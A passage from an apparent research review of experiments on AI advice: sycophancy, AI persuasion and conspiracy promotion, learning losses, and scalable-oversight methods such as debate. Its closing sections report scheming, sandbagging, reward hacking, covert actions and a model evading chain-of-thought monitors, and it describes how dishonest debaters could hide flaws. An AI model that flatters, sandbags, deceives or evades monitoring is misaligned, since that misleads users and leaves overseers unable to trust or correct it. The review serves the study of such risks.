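The Kenyan result seems to conflict with earlier experiments in which weaker workers gained most. Schoenegger and colleagues list several, on customer-support agents, programmers and office workers who write memos. The likely reason for the difference is that a weak writer can replace her own memo with the AI's, whereas a business owner has to choose among the AI's suggestions. Most decisions by governments and companies are more like the owner's. If the Kenyan pattern applies to them, AI advice will widen the gap between well-run and badly run organisations.

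### How people choose an adviser

People often have no record of an adviser's accuracy, so they have to judge the adviser by its recommendations and reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and then read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation.

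For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party because it would show that she cared about her friend. Another also recommended going, but because it would be good for her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself. Participants then said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

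They chose the third kind, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40% of the time. They chose the kind that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the kind that matched only their decision 29% of the time. At least when looking for advice, people don't simply want an AI that agrees with them. A manager who cares most about safety might similarly want to hear the best safety argument for restarting a training run, such as that a stronger model would help build better defences.

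When participants chose advisers for new tasks, the preference faded and they didn't clearly favor any chatbot. They were also more reluctant to use AI when it had more control, turning down every chatbot 12% of the time when they would only consult one and 38% when it would act on their behalf. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse a chatbot's advice or its help with drafting a message.

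Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people may have picked the third chatbot because they thought staying at home was right. The tasks were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether people chose advisers that would help them decide well. Choosing an adviser that shares your values makes sense for a moral dilemma but is much less useful for a forecast, because a model can give reasons you like for a wrong number.

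### Attempts to improve reliance

The most common idea is to show people more about the advice, such as the AI's explanation or how confident it was. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across many experiments, neither made a significant difference on average. Park and colleagues cite earlier work which found that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is correct, and that people check the reasoning less carefully when they agree with the conclusion. These tendencies may help explain the result.

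Another idea is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing them the AI's. If an engineer puts the chance of a failure at 30% before she sees the AI's estimate of 10%, she can see from the gap that either she or the AI has missed something. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she may settle on 12% and never notice. Recording the two separately also lets an organisation combine them by a fixed rule, which Berger found worked better than ordinary advice. But people may defend an answer once they have written it down, which would lead to worse decisions in something like the diagnosis task, where the AI was much better.

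*Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence* (Koon, 2025) goes further and proposes that the AI withhold its answer. The AI would supply information, opposing arguments and the likely trade-offs, and the person would draw the conclusion. Koon hasn't tested the proposal. Withholding the answer would prevent people from copying it, whether it is right or wrong, so the approach suits questions of value better than questions of fact.

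A person and an AI can also divide a task instead of both doing all of it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned them separate parts in advance. These experiments found a gain of 0.22, but the margin of error (−0.42 to 0.87) was so wide that the true effect could easily be a loss.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tried assigning whole questions instead. A language model read each question and sent it either to the AI or to a committee of people, using rules based on who had done better on similar questions in an earlier study. The results were about 15 percentage points below perfect assignment, and on one set of questions they were worse than letting the AI answer everything. The patterns from the earlier study apparently didn't carry over to new subjects. But better assignment couldn't realistically have gained the full 15 points,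 because the perfect score includes lucky guesses. If two people guess independently on yes-or-no questions, at least one will be right 75% of the time.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order with help from a standard mathematical formula and a language model. The average effect was mixed, but by using the model's reasoning to adjust their orders, a sizeable minority did better than the AI alone and better than they would have done with only the formula.

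People may get better at using AI advice with practice if they find out how their decisions turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn. Results were somewhat better in studies where participants learned the outcomes of their decisions, though the evidence for this difference is tentative. Those studies may also have differed in other ways, so settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns participants to get feedback or not.

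People learn slowly from feedback when outcomes are rare. If an AI is right in 60% of its disagreements with an official, the official would need to see how about 190 of them turned out to have a good chance of establishing, by the usual statistical standards, that the AI was the better judge. At one disagreement a week, that would take nearly four years, and the official would have switched to a different model long before then.

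### Ministers and chief executives

The participants in these experiments included students, online workers and doctors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Even expert doctors gained little from a model that did much better than they did. These findings are some reason to expect senior decision-makers to have the same trouble, but they are weak evidence about people whose jobs consist mainly of weighing advice. A minister may be no better than anyone else at forecasting exchange rates and still be good at recognising when an adviser doesn't know enough about a subject.

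Ministers and chief executives also usually have private knowledge that the AI lacks, as OpenAI's managers presumably did in August. In the venture study, people and models read identical summaries, so experiments like it probably underestimate what senior people could contribute. They could also tell the AI what they know, which would improve its advice but leave them with less to add.

In other respects the experiments are probably too optimistic. Participants in the forecasting trial could win money for accuracy and had no reason to prefer one answer to another. An official may want a forecast that supports a policy the government has already announced, or may follow the AI because a mistake is easier to defend if software made it too. Senior people are also often short of time. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how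 broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly under time pressure.

The business owners in Kenya are probably the closest match, because they ran their own organisations, faced open-ended problems and lived with the results. But no experimenter could run the same shop, or a ministry, without the person in charge to see whether the AI would have done better alone. Experiments on such decisions can therefore show whether advice helped, but not whether the person should have had the final say.

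## Experiments on flattery, persuasion and learning

In the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, even a deliberately biased assistant seemed to help. But AI can also worsen people's judgement by telling them they are right when they aren't, arguing skilfully for something false, or doing the work they would have learned from. Randomised experiments have found all three kinds of harm, although some of the effects are smaller than the headline results suggest.

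### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

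The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate. The researchers tested all 11 models between March and August 2025, so current models may have different rates.

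Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery by asking 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. They instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for a random half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unacceptable for the other half. After eight rounds of conversation, the flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, a 25% difference. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

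In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. The effects were larger. Willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower after a flattering reply. When people wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

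People nevertheless preferred the flattery. In the live conversations, they rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

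The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral AI, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, the critical AI criticised people whether or not they had done anything wrong, and someone who apologises for another person's mistake hasn't necessarily shown better judgement. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, since the forum had already agreed that the user was at fault, but participants had no real relationship to lose.

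*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, whose replies went through a second step to remove approving language. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,099 people considered a conflict after a single conversation. The flattered participants blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and were just as able to see that person's side. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams didn't measure quite the same things.

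Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or didn't talk to an AI. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery could have done harm. But afterwards, people in the flattered group were no less intellectually humble than those in the neutral group and no more certain of their views. They also didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person.

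People's preferences about whom to ask for advice did change. Most still preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the flattered group than in the neutral one. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent as much time with other people. The average flattered participant was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. Both differences are small and self-reported. Still, friends and colleagues are often the ones who would point out a mistake, so someone who gradually stops consulting them could make worse decisions even if each conversation with the AI does little harm.

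Giving users a choice of styles may not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Park and colleagues, however, found that people often chose a chatbot that shared their values but recommended a different decision. The two results are consistent if people mainly want an adviser to understand them and can accept disagreement once it does.

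Flattery seems to affect political opinions more clearly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, an effect that Ibrahim and colleagues didn't find in their longer trial. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased.

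Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while praise made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the praise would therefore leave most of the effect on people's views in place. The study had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

### How training on approval produces flattery

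Batista and Griffiths attribute flattery partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

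Training a chatbot on people's preferences can turn a mild preference for flattery into near-constant flattery. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A common version of this training maximises the chatbot's reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, the best strategy is to give the flattering one at odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the flattering answer about 98% of the time.

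Real training usually stops before this point, and people also reward accuracy, but only when they can recognise it. Flattery should therefore be hardest to remove on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, such as who was right in an argument or whether a strategy is wise.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery because it keeps users coming back. But developers also face some commercial pressure to reduce it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything, and the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Public embarrassment can apparently make a developer act on blatant flattery, but it is less likely to do so when users mistake the flattery for good advice.

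### AI against expert persuaders

A flattering AI reinforces what its user already thinks, while a persuasive one can move people towards whatever view its operator chooses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. For example, if an ordinary conversation moved someone's opinion by 10 points, a model that was 51% more persuasive would move it by about 15. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener mattered less.

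The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information quickly. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An organisation that chose the AI adviser its staff found most convincing might therefore get a less accurate one.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human experts. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to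 £1,000.

Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

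The AI's advantage came from its speed. It typically replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. This is good evidence that the AI wins by writing more, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves matter, because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the messages together. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, as a real campaigner might.

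Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

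Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation months before an election is therefore less dangerous than the original results imply. The fading offers less protection to a minister who has to decide the same afternoon, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after repeated conversations.

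Persuasion would probably also be weaker outside a paid study, because few people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger's chatbot. If 5% of the people a campaign contacted did so, and nobody else changed their mind, a 13-point effect would move average opinion among everyone contacted by only 0.65 points. This limit doesn't apply to an AI adviser inside a company or a ministry, because its users have already chosen to consult it.

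### Whether truth is easier to argue for

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive AI might still improve decisions on the whole. An early experiment was encouraging. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans each talk with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later.

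However, this didn't show that truth had an advantage, since nobody had tried using the same method to promote a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or one that argued against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in three of the experiments, and the share of the model's claims that were clearly false when it promoted the theory.

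| Version of GPT-4o | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Telling the model to be accurate made it less than half as persuasive when it promoted a false theory, but barely affected its persuasiveness when it argued against one. The model was therefore considerably better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them, but only when it was told to be accurate.

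The model instructed to be accurate could still mislead people. In about 15% of conversations, it wouldn't promote the theory, and belief in the theory often fell as a result. When it did promote the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model. A model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. For example, it could describe real cases in which a government ran secret experiments without mentioning that they are unrelated to the theory. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled users in much the same way after they banned it from inventing evidence.

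In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude was more persuasive than Gemini even though 41% of its claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this comparison doesn't suggest that more lying makes an AI more convincing. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse, though whether other models do depends on their developers.

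A few other results also suggested that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. In the fourth, people also wrote a social media post and said whether they would post it. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

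Corrections also worked. In a second conversation after the first experiment, people learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes and included an admission of deception, and people who encounter propaganda rarely get either.

Costello and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues both found that listeners can't be relied on to filter out false claims during a conversation. An organisation that wants arguments to lead people to the truth will have to check claims separately or require accuracy from every AI that takes part. Requiring accuracy is much harder when one of the AIs belongs to an opponent.

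### What people learn when AI helps

AI can also weaken people's judgement by reducing how much they practise it. Myra Cheng, who led the first set of flattery experiments, told Stanford University (2026) that she worried people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. The best evidence on learning comes from schoolwork and programming, where researchers can test people after taking the AI away.

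Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with math practice problems. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was instructed not to reveal the answers. These students did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

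The hints therefore prevented the harm, but they didn't produce any measurable learning beyond ordinary practice. The quality of assisted work was also a poor measure of progress, since the largest improvement during practice came with no improvement in the exam. An employer who saw only the assisted work would have thought both groups were learning quickly.

A carefully designed tutor can do better than this. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time, using correct solutions supplied by its developers. The students were tested straight after the lessons, so the study doesn't show how long the learning lasted.

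Learning losses can last for at least several weeks. André Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from research at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 working programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

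Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. They still did much of the thinking themselves, and scored about as well as the group without AI.

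But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of working, and each group contained only a few people. The programmers who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more skilled. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence on this point because it randomized which students got hints and which got answers.

The gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was largest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers also need this skill to check AI-written code. If the same is true of other work, people who let AI do a task while they are learning it may later be worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. But the programmers in the trial had about an hour with the new library, and those who used AI might have caught up given more experience.

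Data on real careers cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, searched the practice records of competitive programmers for signs of AI help, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among newer programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose records showed a larger shift in this direction tended to do better in the contest. This doesn't show that AI made them better, since programmers who had let AI replace their practice would probably have failed to qualify, leaving mostly those who had used it to learn.

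Yao points out that two programmers can produce identical work with AI even though only one of them has learned from it. The same could happen to analysts in a ministry. If they always forecast with AI, their managers can't tell from the forecasts whether the analysts can still judge one themselves. To find out, the managers would have to ask them to make some forecasts without AI.

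## Experiments on judging an adviser that knows more than its user

People have no known correct answer against which to check an AI's advice on whether a training run is safe enough to restart, and the AI may know more about the question than anyone who could check its advice. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge such an adviser anyway. They are hard to test because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes, people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which these methods are needed. Researchers usually address this by choosing questions to which they know the answer and the judge doesn't.

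The simplest method is to let people question the AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did much better than either the assistant or the people alone. *Confirmation bias* re-examined the data and suggests that many people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the rest right, this strategy scores 85%. Its advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The re-examination also found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have chatted longer about harder questions.

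*Confirmation bias* reports a new experiment using questions few people could answer about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After questioning a model that was right 75% of the time, 192 participants improved from 55% to 71% accuracy, which was still less than they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers caught more of its mistakes, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better.

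### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured version of this in 2018. Suppose a company wants to know whether the isolation around its agents will hold. One AI argues that it will and another, equally capable, argues that it won't. Each writes an opening argument, reads the other's and replies, typically for three rounds. A judge then decides which AI is right.

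The AI arguing that the isolation will fail can win by pointing to one unguarded connection. The judge can ask an engineer to inspect that connection, which is much easier than reviewing the whole network. Debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that debaters do best by telling the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time, whereas real advisers usually argue for what they think is true. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, so consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

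### Debates before human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. A tool checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The AI was GPT-4o, with access to relevant scientific sources.

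*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

The table gives the judges' accuracy without help and then with it.

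| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate helped most when the stories were hidden from the judges. Those judges did almost as well as people who had the text, who score about 89% on such questions. But the debaters helped largely by finding evidence for the judge, which would be less useful to an official who has read the same documents as the AI.

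Khan and colleagues also made the AI more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. An organisation that will have persuasive AI advisers anyway therefore has a reason to have them debate each other.

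In the COVID-19 study, debate had a reported advantage of 15 points over a single adviser among judges with mainstream views. About half of this advantage arose because the single adviser made their judgments worse. When the adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had been right, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judges were also badly overconfident after hearing one side. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after a debate. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

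The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The judges had started below 50%, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. Another 127 people saw the same kind of debate before a group discussion and went from 52% to 63% right, which is much harder to attribute to guessing. In a pooled sample, 74% of judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judges.

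### When the judge is also an AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI to do some of the judging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges, using older models, on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with asking the judge model to answer on its own, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

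In the next test, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The judge was as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and only slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Newer AI judges have also had mixed results. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, Claude Sonnet 4's may have fallen (85% to 79%), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions without the debates, so they had little room to improve.

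*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less for itself when it had a critique to read.

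Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test both conditions before relying on an AI critic. It may not need a full debate, because one critique provided nearly all of the benefit. A manager with an hour to spare could ask a second AI to criticise the first one's advice, then spend the hour checking whether the criticism is true.

Debate might be more valuable while a model is still learning. When developers train a model on an AI judge's verdicts, the model can learn to fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed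 close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The lack of a decline matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. People have a similar weakness, since the AI persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had an advantage because they wrote more. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left less room for criticisms that take longer to explain.

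### Splitting an answer into parts

A judge who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check a small piece of it. Decomposition splits an answer into such pieces. Suppose an adviser supports its claim that a network is secure with 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

An opponent can make the judge's search for a flaw much shorter. The adviser sorts its 1,000 claims into ten groups of 100, and each of those into ten groups of ten. The opponent picks the group that contains the flaw, then the smaller group, then the claim itself, so the judge has to check only one claim.

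Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a bad argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is about 37%, yet the opponent can't name any step that looks doubtful. A dishonest adviser could construct such an argument on purpose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural ways of dividing up a debate have this problem.

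*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which one AI splits a problem into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second AI therefore doesn't have to locate the exact mistake in the first one's argument. The method has mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions about the argument and the debaters that may not hold for a messy policy question.

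### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization assumes that the judge will make mistakes. *Confirmation bias* describes the method as training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and testing whether the strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker one. This is possible because the strong model may already be able to recognise true answers, and so need only a rough indication that it should give them.

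For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% with perfect teaching, a score of 75% means the model has closed half the gap. The method works less well when the teacher's mistakes are consistent. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but a teacher who consistently prefers flattering answers may teach the model to flatter. People's mistakes about politics and strategy are often consistent, so the method is riskier there than the example suggests.

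### An adviser with aims of its own

The advisers in most of these experiments argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. A more worrying adviser would have its own aim and hide facts that got in the way, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Debate may not help against such an adviser, because the debaters are often copies of one model. If training has given both copies a reason to hide the same flaw, the judge may never hear about it.

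Training can reduce such behaviour. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training models to consult written principles against deception before they act. In controlled tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But a few serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised they were being tested. Even if the 0.4% rate held outside the tests, a system handling 1,000 such tasks a day would act covertly in about four of them.

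The debate training at Google also raised accuracy when the researchers prompted the model to be misaligned. That is encouraging, but a prompted aim is presumably easier to train away than one the model acquired in training.

Another safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of deception. The monitoring works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. If a developer rewarded honest-looking reasoning, the model might learn to produce it whether or not it was honest. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

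The evidence on this safeguard changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that 13 models couldn't reliably control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, even when researchers told them to (Bishop 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). By September, OpenAI's tests of Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", according to the model's safety card, quoted in Gizmodo. Sify adds that Astra could sometimes deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

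OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. But a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch. If one adviser in 100 is hiding something and monitors catch 90% of such advisers, one that passes has a 0.1% chance of hiding something. If monitors catch only 50%, the chance is 0.5%, so a clean record is now weaker evidence that an adviser is hiding nothing.

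Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can run the same layers several times before producing a word, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

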